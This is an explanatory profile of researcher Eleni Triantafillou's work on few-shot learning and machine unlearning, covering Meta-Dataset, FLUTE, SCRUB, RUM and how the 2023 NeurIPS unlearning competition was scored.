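# Eleni Triantafillou: from few-shot learning in Toronto to machine unlearning at Google DeepMind

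## Who is Eleni Triantafillou, and what did she work on as a student in Toronto?

Eleni Triantafillou is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. She studied at the University of Toronto from 2011 to 2021. Most of her papers from those years deal with few-shot learning, in which a model learns to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples per class. She has since turned to machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data, or the behaviour those data represent.

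| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | Bachelor's degree in computer science, University of Toronto |
| 2015–2017 | Master's degree in computer science, University of Toronto |
| 2017–2021 | Doctorate in computer science, University of Toronto |
| 2018–2021 | Internships and student research posts at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning group, in Montreal and Toronto |
| Since 2021 | Research scientist in London, first at Google Brain and now at Google DeepMind |

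### The basic terms

Suppose someone gives a model one labelled photograph of each of five bird species that were absent from its training data, then has it sort new photographs among the five. Researchers call this a 5-way 1-shot task because it has five classes and one labelled example of each. The labelled photographs are the task's support set, and the ones to sort are its query set. In *Announcing Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou and Dumoulin (2020) gave the practical reason for studying such tasks, which is that deep learning often depends on large amounts of hand-labelled data.

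Meta-learning, one approach to the problem, trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns new tasks faster. In each practice task, or episode, the model takes in a support set and predicts labels for a query set, and training adjusts its weights based on its errors in those predictions.

Unlearning, by contrast, starts with a model that has already been trained. If a hospital trains a model on 10,000 scans and 100 patients later withdraw theirs, those 100 scans are the forget set and the other 9,900 are the retain set. A model trained from scratch on only the retain set is called the retrained model, and it is the usual standard for successful forgetting. Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for methods that get close to the same result with less.

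### Toronto and Google Brain

Richard Zemel and Raquel Urtasun advised both of her graduate degrees. Zemel co-founded the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and Urtasun also held a post at Uber's self-driving unit. Triantafillou writes on her website that she defended her doctoral thesis, *Towards Strong Generalization from Few Examples*, in the summer of 2021. On her CV she dates the degree to November, possibly because the university conferred it some months after the defence. In her work that year, "strong generalization" means learning classes from datasets not used in training.

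In her early papers, Triantafillou worked with Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist, and others on automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A workshop paper in 2015 and a conference paper in 2017 dealt with goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as that a robot must visit every room and never leave a door open behind it. The 2017 paper covered the harder case in which an action can have more than one outcome. By then she had also written a workshop paper with Zemel, Urtasun and Jamie Ryan Kiros on sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of sentences.

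Triantafillou began working at Google as an intern in Montreal in the summer of 2018. She then held five more posts at the company, one in Toronto and the rest in Montreal, the last of which ended in April 2021. Hugo Larochelle, a Google Brain researcher, supervised all six, and Vincent Dumoulin co-supervised the last. In 2019 she won a Canadian government doctoral scholarship worth 70,000 Canadian dollars over two years.

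At the Vector Institute, she ran a reading group on meta-learning with fellow student Mengye Ren from 2019 and belonged to the equity, diversity and inclusion group. She also spoke about few-shot learning at the institute's summer school in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

### Getting more out of each batch

When she began on the subject, siamese networks, which compare images in pairs, were a common way to learn a similarity measure. In *Few-Shot Learning Through an Information Retrieval Lens*, Triantafillou, Zemel and Urtasun (2017) objected that such methods adjust the positions of only two or three examples at a time, which is wasteful when examples are scarce. Their alternative borrows from search engines by treating each image in a training batch as a query and ranking all the others by their similarity to it. Images of the same class as the query count as the relevant results.

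They graded each ranking by its average precision. Precision at a given rank is the share of images at that rank or higher that are relevant, and average precision is the mean of these values over the ranks that hold relevant images. If a query has two relevant images and they land at ranks 1 and 3, precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. It would be 1 if the images landed at ranks 1 and 2, and 0.58 if the images landed at ranks 2 and 3. The training objective is to raise the mean average precision over all queries in the batch.

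Average precision changes only in jumps, when two images swap places, so gradient descent (the usual training method, which takes small steps down a slope) has no slope to follow. Triantafillou and her co-authors solved this by treating a whole ranking as a single output with a score. For each query, the score compares how similar the relevant and irrelevant images are to the query. It adds the difference for each pair where the ranking puts the relevant image higher, and subtracts it where the ranking does not. At each training step, an algorithm looks for a ranking with a high score but poor average precision, and the update pushes the network away from it. One version of the method, a structural support vector machine, pushes the network towards the correct ranking. The other, direct loss minimisation, uses the network's current ranking for comparison instead. They also sketch a proof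 that the rankings for different queries cannot contradict one another, so the computer can process them in parallel.

The main test was mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes of photographs. In 5-way 1-shot tasks, the better version scored 50.3%, against 48.4% for a siamese network and 49.4% for Prototypical Networks, a method from Zemel's group that represents each class by the average of its examples' embeddings. Triantafillou and colleagues counted this as a new record, although the margins of error, about ±0.8 points, overlap. With five examples per class, Prototypical Networks scored higher, 68.2% to 63.9%. The method also needed a multiplier that is not part of its theory. When the weight on the bad ranking was 1 instead of 10, direct loss minimisation dropped from 50.3% to 41.6% in the 1-shot test.

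In the comparison most relevant to their argument, they trained a siamese network on the same batches. Their method learned faster, and its advantage was clearest when a batch held few examples of each class. They also introduced a task called few-shot retrieval, in which a model is given an image from an unseen class and has to find other images of that class in a pool. With five classes in the pool, their method reached a mean average precision of 53.0%, against 51.2% for the siamese network.

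In *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) added unlabelled images to each task and used them to refine the class averages of Prototypical Networks. On tieredImageNet, a 608-class benchmark they built for this work, the best version raised 1-shot accuracy from 46.5% to 52.4%, or to 51.4% when the unlabelled images included distractors from irrelevant classes.

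### Testing across ten datasets

By 2019 the usual few-shot learning benchmarks no longer distinguished good methods from better ones. Most recent methods scored very high on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and close to one another on mini-ImageNet. The tasks were also artificially uniform, with the same number of classes and examples every time and test classes from the same dataset as the training classes. In *Meta-Dataset*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2020, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) combined ten existing image datasets into a harder and more varied test.

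According to the paper's closing note on contributions, she came up with the idea with Larochelle and Kevin Swersky, developed the core of the project, implemented Prototypical Networks, and led most of the writing.

The table lists the ten datasets with the accuracy of Proto-MAML, the method that did best overall. Training used either ImageNet alone or the eight datasets that supply training classes. The other two, Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, were used only for testing.

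| Dataset | Contents | Trained on ImageNet only (%) | Trained on all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| Omniglot | 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | 63.4 | 82.7 |
| Aircraft | 102 aircraft models | 56.0 | 75.2 |
| Birds | 200 species | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Textures | 47 kinds of texture | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| Quick Draw | Drawings in 345 categories | 51.5 | 66.8 |
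| Fungi | Nearly 1,500 species of wild mushroom | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Flowers | 102 categories | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Traffic Signs | 43 classes of German road sign | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| MSCOCO | Objects cropped from photographs, 80 classes | 43.7 | 41.7 |

A program creates each task by picking a dataset at random and then a number of classes, from 5 up to 50 or the dataset's total, whichever is smaller. It chooses classes differently for ImageNet and Omniglot because their classes form a hierarchy. An Omniglot task uses characters from a single alphabet. An ImageNet task uses the classes under one branch of the tree, which may cover only a group of similar animals or a much broader category.

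The program then picks the same number of images from each class, at most ten, for the query set. To set the size of the support set, it counts the remaining images, up to 100 per class, and multiplies the total by a random fraction between 0 and 1, with a limit of 500 images for the whole task. For example, with ten classes of 60 images each, the query set would take 10 images from each class and leave 50, so a fraction of 0.2 would give a support set of 100. The program divides the support set among the classes in proportion to class size, times a random factor between one half and two, so one class could get nearly four times as many examples as another even when the classes are the same size.

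Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven methods by average rank over the ten datasets, where 1 is best. With all eight training datasets, Proto-MAML came first at 1.5 and Prototypical Networks second at 2.85. A plain baseline, which trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new output layer to each task, came third at 3.6. On Traffic Signs, the baseline scored highest, with 66.7% compared with 52.4% for Proto-MAML.

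They invented Proto-MAML, which builds on MAML, a meta-learning method that seeks starting weights from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. Their version of MAML sets the output layer to zero at the start of each task, while Proto-MAML sets it using the class averages. Prototypical Networks score an image with embedding g against a class average c by −‖g − c‖², which expands to −‖g‖² + 2c·g − ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every class, so it can be dropped. The other two terms form a linear layer with weights 2c and bias −‖c‖², which training can then adjust.

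Two of the findings were awkward for the field. More varied training data helped a great deal on Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw, which look least like ImageNet, but it did not generally improve results on the other datasets across the methods as a group. Meta-learning itself also helped little. The researchers compared it with taking embeddings from ordinary training and applying the meta-learners' procedures only at test time. Full meta-learning was usually slightly better when ImageNet was the only training source, but with all the datasets the benefit often vanished, and sometimes meta-learning did harm.

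The exact ranking of the methods is not fully reliable, because it depended on tuning. Between acceptance and publication, Triantafillou and her coauthors raised one of MAML's learning rates from 0.01 to about 0.1 at John Bronskill's suggestion, and MAML's accuracy on Aircraft rose from 52.8% to 76.4%.

### One network, a few adjustable parts

The question of how to profit from mixed training data was still open, and it became the subject of her last major student paper. Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, proposed a method called FLUTE. Most of an image network's weights sit in convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. FLUTE shares these among all eight training datasets and calls them the template. Each dataset then gets a small private set of numbers, called FiLM parameters, which multiply each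 feature by one value (γ) and add another (β):

FiLM(x) = γ × x + β

During training, every image affects the template, but only a dataset's own images affect its γ and β. This is meant to keep the template general by having γ and β capture whatever is specific to drawings or to birds.

A task from an unseen dataset needs a new set of γ and β, and a handful of images is little to fit them on, so the starting point matters. A separate network, the Blender, estimates how likely the support set is to have come from each of the eight training datasets. FLUTE then averages the eight existing sets of FiLM parameters, weighted by these probabilities. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Blender sensibly gave almost all the weight to Quick Draw. Starting from this average, FLUTE takes six steps of gradient descent on the support set, with the template frozen, and then assigns each query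 image to the class with the most similar average.

The test added MNIST and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, making five unseen datasets. FLUTE averaged 69.9% on the five, compared with 66.8% for Simple CNAPs, the best earlier method. Triantafillou and her colleagues claimed a gain of more than five points, which is correct for SUR and URT, two rivals with about eight times as many parameters, but the gain over Simple CNAPs is 3.1 points. About 70% of that gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets and about a quarter from MSCOCO, where FLUTE still trailed SUR by 2.4 points. On Traffic Signs, FLUTE and Simple CNAPs were statistically level. On new classes from the eight familiar datasets, URT scored slightly higher than FLUTE, 77.3% to 76.2%.

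The experiments on FLUTE's parts are stronger evidence for its design. Starting γ and β from neutral values instead of the Blender's proposal cut the average accuracy on unseen datasets to 64.4%, and starting from ImageNet's values cut it to 66.7%. Training the template on ImageNet alone, with the Blender still in place, lowered it to 57.8%. Training on varied data, which had helped most methods very little in 2019, therefore raised FLUTE's average by about twelve points.

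Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledged that such numbers are fragile. They trained the Blender's classifier five times with different settings, and the average on unseen datasets ranged from 67.2% to 69.9%. The headline figure is the top of that range, although they chose the run by its validation score. They also reported an error that had inflated earlier results. Traffic Signs consists of 30-frame sequences, each showing one physical sign, and Meta-Dataset's example code left these unshuffled, so near-identical frames often landed in both the support and the query set. Correcting the error lowered FLUTE's score on Traffic Signs from 74.8% to 58.4%.

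All these scores are now out of date, but researchers kept testing on unseen datasets. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) uses the same 13 datasets, with the same five unseen ones. The problem was still large enough for a doctoral thesis at the University of Waikato, Wang's *Feature Extractor Stacking for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2024).

The term "few-shot" has spread to work with large pretrained models. *Promptagator* (2022) uses it to describe building a text search system from at most eight examples of the search task, and tests the approach on 18 datasets. Few-shot image retrieval now also searches larger pools than the 50 or 200 images used in 2017. In *FoundYou* (2026), a large pretrained model first picks out 1,000 candidates, and the system then re-ranks them to find one particular object. Its mean average precision rises from 30.1% with one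 reference picture to 34.2% with four.

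## How did she move from few-shot learning to machine unlearning at Google?

Triantafillou joined Google Brain in London as a research scientist in 2021. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. She is a senior research scientist there, according to her website. Since 2024 she has also been an action editor for the machine learning journal TMLR, handling submissions and deciding on them.

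Judging by her talks and conference work, her focus shifted from few-shot learning to unlearning around 2023. In 2021 she gave an invited talk at the NeurIPS workshop on meta-learning. In 2022 she helped organise that workshop and gave a NeurIPS tutorial on the role of meta-learning in few-shot learning. In 2023 she co-led the first NeurIPS competition on unlearning, and in 2024 she and colleagues taught a tutorial on unlearning at CVPR, a computer vision conference. She also kept up her older interests, serving as an area chair for the AutoML conference in 2022 and 2023 and as associate program chair of CoLLAs, a conference on lifelong learning, in 2025. Her entry on the TMLR board still lists few-shot learning and domain adaptation among her fields, but not unlearning.

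### Her own account

Triantafillou (2024) opened her CoLLAs keynote, *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, with what she called the dream: lifelong systems that adapt to new tasks more and more quickly. She illustrated it with Meta-Dataset, then updated it to include removing knowledge, data points or tasks as well as adding them.

Her reasons were practical. Models are increasingly expensive to train, and the more data they learn from, the more likely it is that some of it will have to change. Facts go out of date, licences expire, and developers discover wrong labels or poisoned examples after training. The slides don't include a more personal reason for the change. She ended them by returning to lifelong learning with two open questions: whether unlearning one set of examples makes the next set easier to unlearn, and whether it can bring back examples the model had already forgotten.

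### Adapting a bird-song classifier

One paper from this period, on source-free domain adaptation, has something in common with both of her subjects. Source-free domain adaptation means adapting a trained model to a new kind of data using only unlabelled examples, without the original training data. It deals with unfamiliar data, as few-shot learning does, and starts from a trained model, as unlearning does. The paper links the two by subject more than by time, since it and the earliest unlearning paper on her website both appeared in February 2023.

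*In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues, 2023) examines whether methods developed on images also work on sound. Malik Boudiaf, then an intern at Google, proposed the paper's new method and ran all the experiments. Triantafillou co-advised the project with Vincent Dumoulin, influenced its direction and helped frame the method.

The team trained a classifier on Xeno-Canto, a collection of recordings that covers 10,932 bird species, with one target bird per recording. They then tried to adapt it to recordings of everything audible at a site, where several birds may sing at once over wind and rain. They tuned each adaptation method on a collection of these site recordings from the High Sierras and tested it on six others. Their main measure was mean average precision, as in her 2017 paper, but here it scored how the model ranked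 the possible species in each recording.

Several established methods made the classifier worse. Pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own best guesses, raised the score on the tuning collection from 63.8% to 72.0% but lowered it from 51.8% to 28.0% in Hawai'i. TENT, which trains a model to make more confident predictions, lowered the score on all six test collections. Boudiaf and colleagues suggest that this happens because a recording can contain any number of species, so the classifier can become confident by predicting that no bird is present. In the usual image tests, each picture has exactly one label, so a model can only become more confident by favouring one class. That cannot be the full explanation, because TENT still collapsed in several places when they kept only recordings of a single bird.

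Their method, NOTELA, also trains on the model's guesses, but it randomly switches off parts of the network during training and adjusts the guesses so that similar recordings get similar labels. It had the highest mean average precision on all six collections, between 4.0 and 14.1 points above the unadapted classifier. On four image benchmarks it came first twice, second once and fourth once. On the tuning collection, removing the random switching-off lowered the score from 78.1% to 61.3%, below that of the unadapted classifier, while removing the rule about similar recordings lowered it by only 1.1 points.

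### Collaborators at Warwick and Google

She wrote her main unlearning papers with two groups, one of them at the University of Warwick. Peter Triantafillou supervises the doctoral candidate Kairan Zhao there, and Meghdad Kurmanji was there too but had moved to Cambridge by 2024. She, Kurmanji and Peter Triantafillou also published a 2024 study of unlearning in databases that use trained models.

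The other group, at Google, includes Dumoulin, who has worked with her since her student years, and Jamie Hayes, who co-wrote the paper on her first unlearning method. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind in Toronto, has also recently turned to unlearning, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Michael Mozer co-wrote *From Dormant to Deleted*, a paper on whether forgotten data can return.

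### SCRUB: a copy that moves away from the original

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Peter Triantafillou and colleagues argued that forgetting means different things in different uses. A developer removing a harmful bias wants the model never to repeat the labels in the data to be forgotten. When a user asks for deletion, the model should do about as well on that user's data as on data it never saw, because unusually bad predictions would reveal the deletion. Eleni Triantafillou made a related point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), which separates two problems that researchers had been calling by the same name.

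Their method, SCRUB, begins by copying the original model. The original, called the teacher, stays fixed, and only the copy, called the student, changes. For any example x, d(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, which is zero when the predictions match and grows as they separate. Suppose the teacher gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, while the student gives 50% to each. Then d = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Training looks for student weights that make this sum as small as possible:

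α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average classification loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on the data it should retain, and the second keeps it accurate on that data. The last term has a minus sign, so the sum also shrinks when the student's predictions on the forget set move away from the teacher's. The researchers choose the weights α and γ. They first tried the last term alone, but this also damaged performance on the retain set.

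Pursuing both aims at once made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set, which pushes the student away from the teacher, and a pass through the retain set, which pulls it back. The experiments used two to ten passes through the forget set. If any damage remains, SCRUB ends with extra passes through the retain set to repair it.

For privacy, the researchers add a step called rewinding, because SCRUB pushes the error on the forget set as high as it can, which may be suspiciously high. To find the right level without retraining a model, they set aside unseen examples with the same mix of classes as the forget set and measure the final student's error on them. They then go back to the saved version of the student whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. If the final student gets 20% of the unseen examples wrong, they pick the version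 that got about 20% of the forget set wrong. Rewinding cannot help if training stops while the error on the forget set is still too low.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested SCRUB on three uses:

- **Removing bias.** The aim was the highest possible error on the forget set. SCRUB was the most consistent of the methods they compared, and it did little harm to accuracy on other data.
- **Resolving confusion.** They swapped the labels of 50 training images from each of two classes, trained a model, and then asked each method to forget the 100 mislabelled images. On 200 test images from the two classes, the original model mistook one class for the other 92 times on average. SCRUB brought this down to about 20, close to the retrained model's 18, and the next best method reached 27.
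- **Protecting privacy.** They used a membership inference attack, in which a classifier tries to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones by the model's loss on each. An accuracy of 50% means that the attack does no better than guessing.

The privacy results show why rewinding matters. When the forget set was 100 images from one class, the attack was right 65.3% of the time on the original ResNet, a standard image network. Plain SCRUB raised that to 78.0%, making the images it was meant to forget easier to spot. Rewinding lowered the figure to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for the retrained model. A simpler method that retrains only the last layers did better in this case, at 53.0%, but was less reliable elsewhere. In the other three settings in this comparison, the attack was right between 52.0% and 54.3% of the time after SCRUB without rewinding.

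SCRUB comes with no mathematical guarantee, and the tests used small images and modest networks. Kurmanji and colleagues warned that anyone using it should still audit the resulting model.

### Why some examples are harder to forget

SCRUB treats every example in the forget set the same way. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) asked whether some examples are harder to forget than others. The two Triantafillous are joint senior authors of this paper.

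The researchers first needed one number for the balance between forgetting and staying useful. Their "tug of war" score compares the unlearned model with the retrained model:

ToW = (1 − Δ forget) × (1 − Δ retain) × (1 − Δ test)

Each Δ is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracy on that set of data. A perfect match scores 1. If the models differ by 10 points on the forget set, 5 on the retain set and 2 on the test set, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84.

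They then sorted the training images by memorization score, a measure they took from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For an example i, it is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

where the probabilities cover repeated training runs with different random settings. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, since a model can recognise it from all the other cats. A truck mislabelled as a cat might score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, because a model will only give that label if it has seen that very example.

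Zhao and colleagues made three forget sets of 3,000 images from each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One set had the lowest memorization scores, one had scores nearest 0.5 and one had the highest. Most unlearning methods did worse as memorization rose. For the least memorized images, even leaving the original model unchanged gave a good unlearning score. This follows from the definitions, since a model retrained without those images would also get them right. The unlearning score compares only accuracy, so it cannot show whether the images left some other trace in the model.

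Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set showed the opposite pattern. They did well on highly memorized images, which a retrained model also gets wrong, and badly on ordinary ones. A second source of difficulty is entanglement, the paper's term for how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal representation. Every method did worse as entanglement rose, and the wrong-label methods were affected most. If a forgotten image sits next to a retained one, teaching the model a wrong label for the first is likely to spoil its answer for the second.

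### Forgetting in stages

Because different methods suit different examples, Zhao and colleagues proposed RUM, a procedure that divides the forget set into groups of examples with similar memorization scores and picks a method for each group. It then unlearns the groups one after another, treating each group as part of the retain set until it is unlearned.

They tried this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each level of memorization. They also split the images at random to test whether the grouping itself helps. The table gives the tug of war score when they used a single method on all the images.

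| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: more training on the retain set | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse: fine-tuning that favours weights near zero | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+: fine-tuning while raising the loss on the forget set | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn: training the most relevant weights on wrong labels | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

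Random groups lowered every score, so the gain comes from grouping similar examples together. The researchers found that SalUn benefits partly because later stages repair the damage its first stage does to the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

The full procedure also chooses a method for each group. On CIFAR-10, it applied no unlearning method to the least memorized images, fine-tuned for the middle group and used SalUn for the rest. This raised the score to 0.965, the best result, though its margin of error overlaps with that of fine-tuning in three stages. The benefit was clearer in a membership inference test, where the gap from the retrained model fell from 0.099 with staged fine-tuning to 0.034. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, so choosing separately didn't help.

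The forget set in this experiment is artificial, with a third of its images from the top of the memorization scale. Most real training images are near the bottom, so the procedure may help less with an ordinary deletion request. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) also objects that RUM needs memorization scores, which require training many models. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this with C-proxy, a substitute that averages the model's confidence in the correct label over the course of training. It takes less compute and produced similar gains.

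### Where memorization sits and how long forgetting takes

Triantafillou and Dziugaite co-wrote two 2025 papers on the link between memorization and unlearning. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing where a network memorizes an example helps with unlearning it, in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*. If only a small part of the network stores the example, changing just that part should do less damage.

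Earlier researchers disagreed about where in a network memorization occurs. Some had found it mainly in the layers nearest the output, while others had found it scattered across the network in places that depend on the example. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested both ideas. Choosing whole layers without regard to the forget set led to either poor forgetting or lower accuracy. Choosing weights based on the forget set worked better. Their method, DEL, resets the weights it identifies as critical for those examples, then retrains only those weights on the retain set. They tested it on three image datasets, each with a different network. In the preprint, they called the results a new state of the art, but in the published abstract they claim only better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods.

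Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, put the difficulty of forgetting on a firmer mathematical footing. Earlier theory relied on a worst-case limit that treated every example as if it were the most influential one possible. They replaced it with a separate "privacy loss" P for each example, which depends on how strongly the example pulled on the weights during training. It sets an upper limit on how far the trained model can differ from one that never saw the example. For training with added random noise, they proved that fine-tuning on the retain set forgets a single example after k steps if

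k ≥ A × ln((B × P + C) / (δ − ε))

Here δ is the permitted distance from the retrained model, ε is a gap that more steps do not close, and A, B and C do not depend on the example. Because of the logarithm, once P is large, an example with ten times the privacy loss needs only a fixed number of extra steps.

To test the prediction, Sepahvand and colleagues ranked training images by privacy loss and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each. They counted how many passes of fine-tuning it took to come within 5% of the retrained model on measures such as accuracy and resistance to membership inference. Sets with higher privacy losses took more passes, even with ordinary training without added noise, which the proof does not cover. Privacy losses correlated strongly with C-proxy, the 2024 measure that takes little compute, which gives that measure some theoretical support. The images with the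 highest privacy losses also took longer to forget than those that C-proxy identified as hardest.

The proof covers only one example at a time, while real requests often involve many. The researchers tried an existing bound for groups, but it was too loose to distinguish forget sets they knew differed in difficulty. They left finding a tighter bound as an open problem.

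## How has she tried to measure whether a model has forgotten?

Methods such as SCRUB don't guarantee that a model has forgotten, and since 2023 Triantafillou has worked on how to test this reliably. Some of that work casts doubt on the tests in her earlier papers.

### The formal definition

Her starting point is the retrained model. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, set out a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. An unlearning algorithm meets the definition for given values of ε and δ if, for every set R of possible models,

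Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Here D is the training data, S the forget set and D∖S the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained one. U is the unlearning algorithm, which starts from the original model and can use both S and D. Pr[… ∈ R] is the probability that the resulting model is in R.

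Suppose δ is 0 and e^ε is 2, which makes ε about 0.69. If 10% of retrained models fall in some set R, the first inequality requires at least 5% of unlearned models to fall there, and the second allows at most 20%. A positive δ loosens each limit by a small fixed amount. When ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so even two models retrained on the same data differ. With only one unlearned and one retrained model, nobody could tell whether a difference between them came from incomplete forgetting or from chance.

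Triantafillou and her co-authors call their version weaker than earlier ones because it covers only one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. In 2026 she argued that it is also limited to untraining.

### A competition to forget faces

She and her co-organisers used this definition to judge the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which ran on the data science site Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November 2023. It drew 1,338 people in 1,121 teams (rounded up to nearly 1,200 in the abstract of the findings paper).

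The task simulated a request from some of the people in the training data to have their pictures deleted. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of faces from a dataset called CASIA-SURF into ten age groups, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. The pictures to be deleted, called the forget set, made up about 2% of the training images. The set included either all of a person's pictures or none of them.

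Contestants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models, and the organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. Each entry had to complete 512 unlearning runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds a run, which is roughly 20% of the time it takes to retrain. The final ranking used a new split of the data into forget and retain sets.

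### How the score works

Scoring began with 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones. For each photograph in the forget set, the organisers recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct age group and rescaled it to make the values easier to compare. This produced two sets of 512 values per photograph, one for each type of model, which should have similar distributions if unlearning has worked.

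An attack here is a simple rule for guessing which pile a number came from. One kind of rule uses a single cut-off, and the other uses two and assigns everything between them to the pile with the sharper peak. The organisers tried both kinds with many different cut-offs and recorded two error rates for each rule. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule labels as retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels as unlearned.

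These error rates put a floor under ε. Let R be the models that the attack labels "retrained". Retrained models land there with probability 1 − FNR and unlearned models with probability FPR, so the first inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging it, and doing the same for the models labelled "unlearned", gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR)

With δ = 0, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the first expression gives ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 and the second gives ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, so ε is at least 2.08. An attack with both error rates at 0.5 gives ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The organisers kept the highest value from any attack, because a weak attack can fail even when the model has not forgotten.

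With 512 models in each pile, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so no finite estimate of ε can exceed about 6.2. If an attack separated the piles perfectly, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one of its error rates was zero, they discarded the attack because they assumed that testing more models would have revealed some errors.

Each photograph then earns points, and the points halve with every rise of 0.5 in ε:

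points = 2 / 2ⁿ, where n is ε / 0.5 rounded down

The photograph with ε = 2.08 has n = 4 and earns 0.125 points, while one with ε below 0.5 earns 2. (The paper's text numbers the steps from 1 instead of 0, which would halve every score but leave the ranking alone.) The average over the forget set is the forgetting quality, F. The final score also takes account of accuracy:

score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

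An algorithm that keeps 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets therefore keeps about 90% of F.

The organisers averaged each method's results across the photographs. They considered scoring each method only by the photograph it forgot least well, but many methods did equally badly on that measure, and the result would have been too pessimistic. A good average can still hide a few people whose pictures the model has barely forgotten.

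### Did the entries beat earlier methods?

For the findings paper, Triantafillou and colleagues reran seven of the top eight entries with 1,024 models of each kind. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it. Several of the seven beat the established methods, including SCRUB, on both forgetting and the final score. SCRUB kept accuracy high but did poorly on this measure of forgetting.

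The comparison favours the new entries, whose developers had spent weeks improving this score. To make it fairer, the researchers tuned the older methods on the same score, but only over a small grid of settings. They also tested all the methods on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, with little or no retuning. Only some of the entries stayed ahead on that dataset, and an older method that trains on random labels beat several of them.

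Most entries worked in two phases, called "erase" and "repair" in the paper. In the erase phase, some teams reset whole layers of the network, some added random noise to the weights, and one pushed the model's predictions on the forget set towards random guessing. Most then trained on the retain set to repair the damage. The entry with the best forgetting quality, named Sebastian after its author, reset the 99% of weights closest to zero before retraining, but its score fell the most when adjusted for accuracy.

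The phases can't be freely swapped between entries. When the researchers moved one team's repair phase into two other entries without retuning, one entry improved slightly and the other got worse.

Different unlearning methods have trouble with some of the same photographs, but not all. When the researchers added up each photograph's ε over twelve methods, a few totals came close to the maximum, which means those photographs were hard for every method. Others were easy for all twelve. But the hardest photographs for the two methods with the best forgetting quality differed considerably. Difficulty therefore depends on the method as well as the example, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that methods respond differently to memorization scores.

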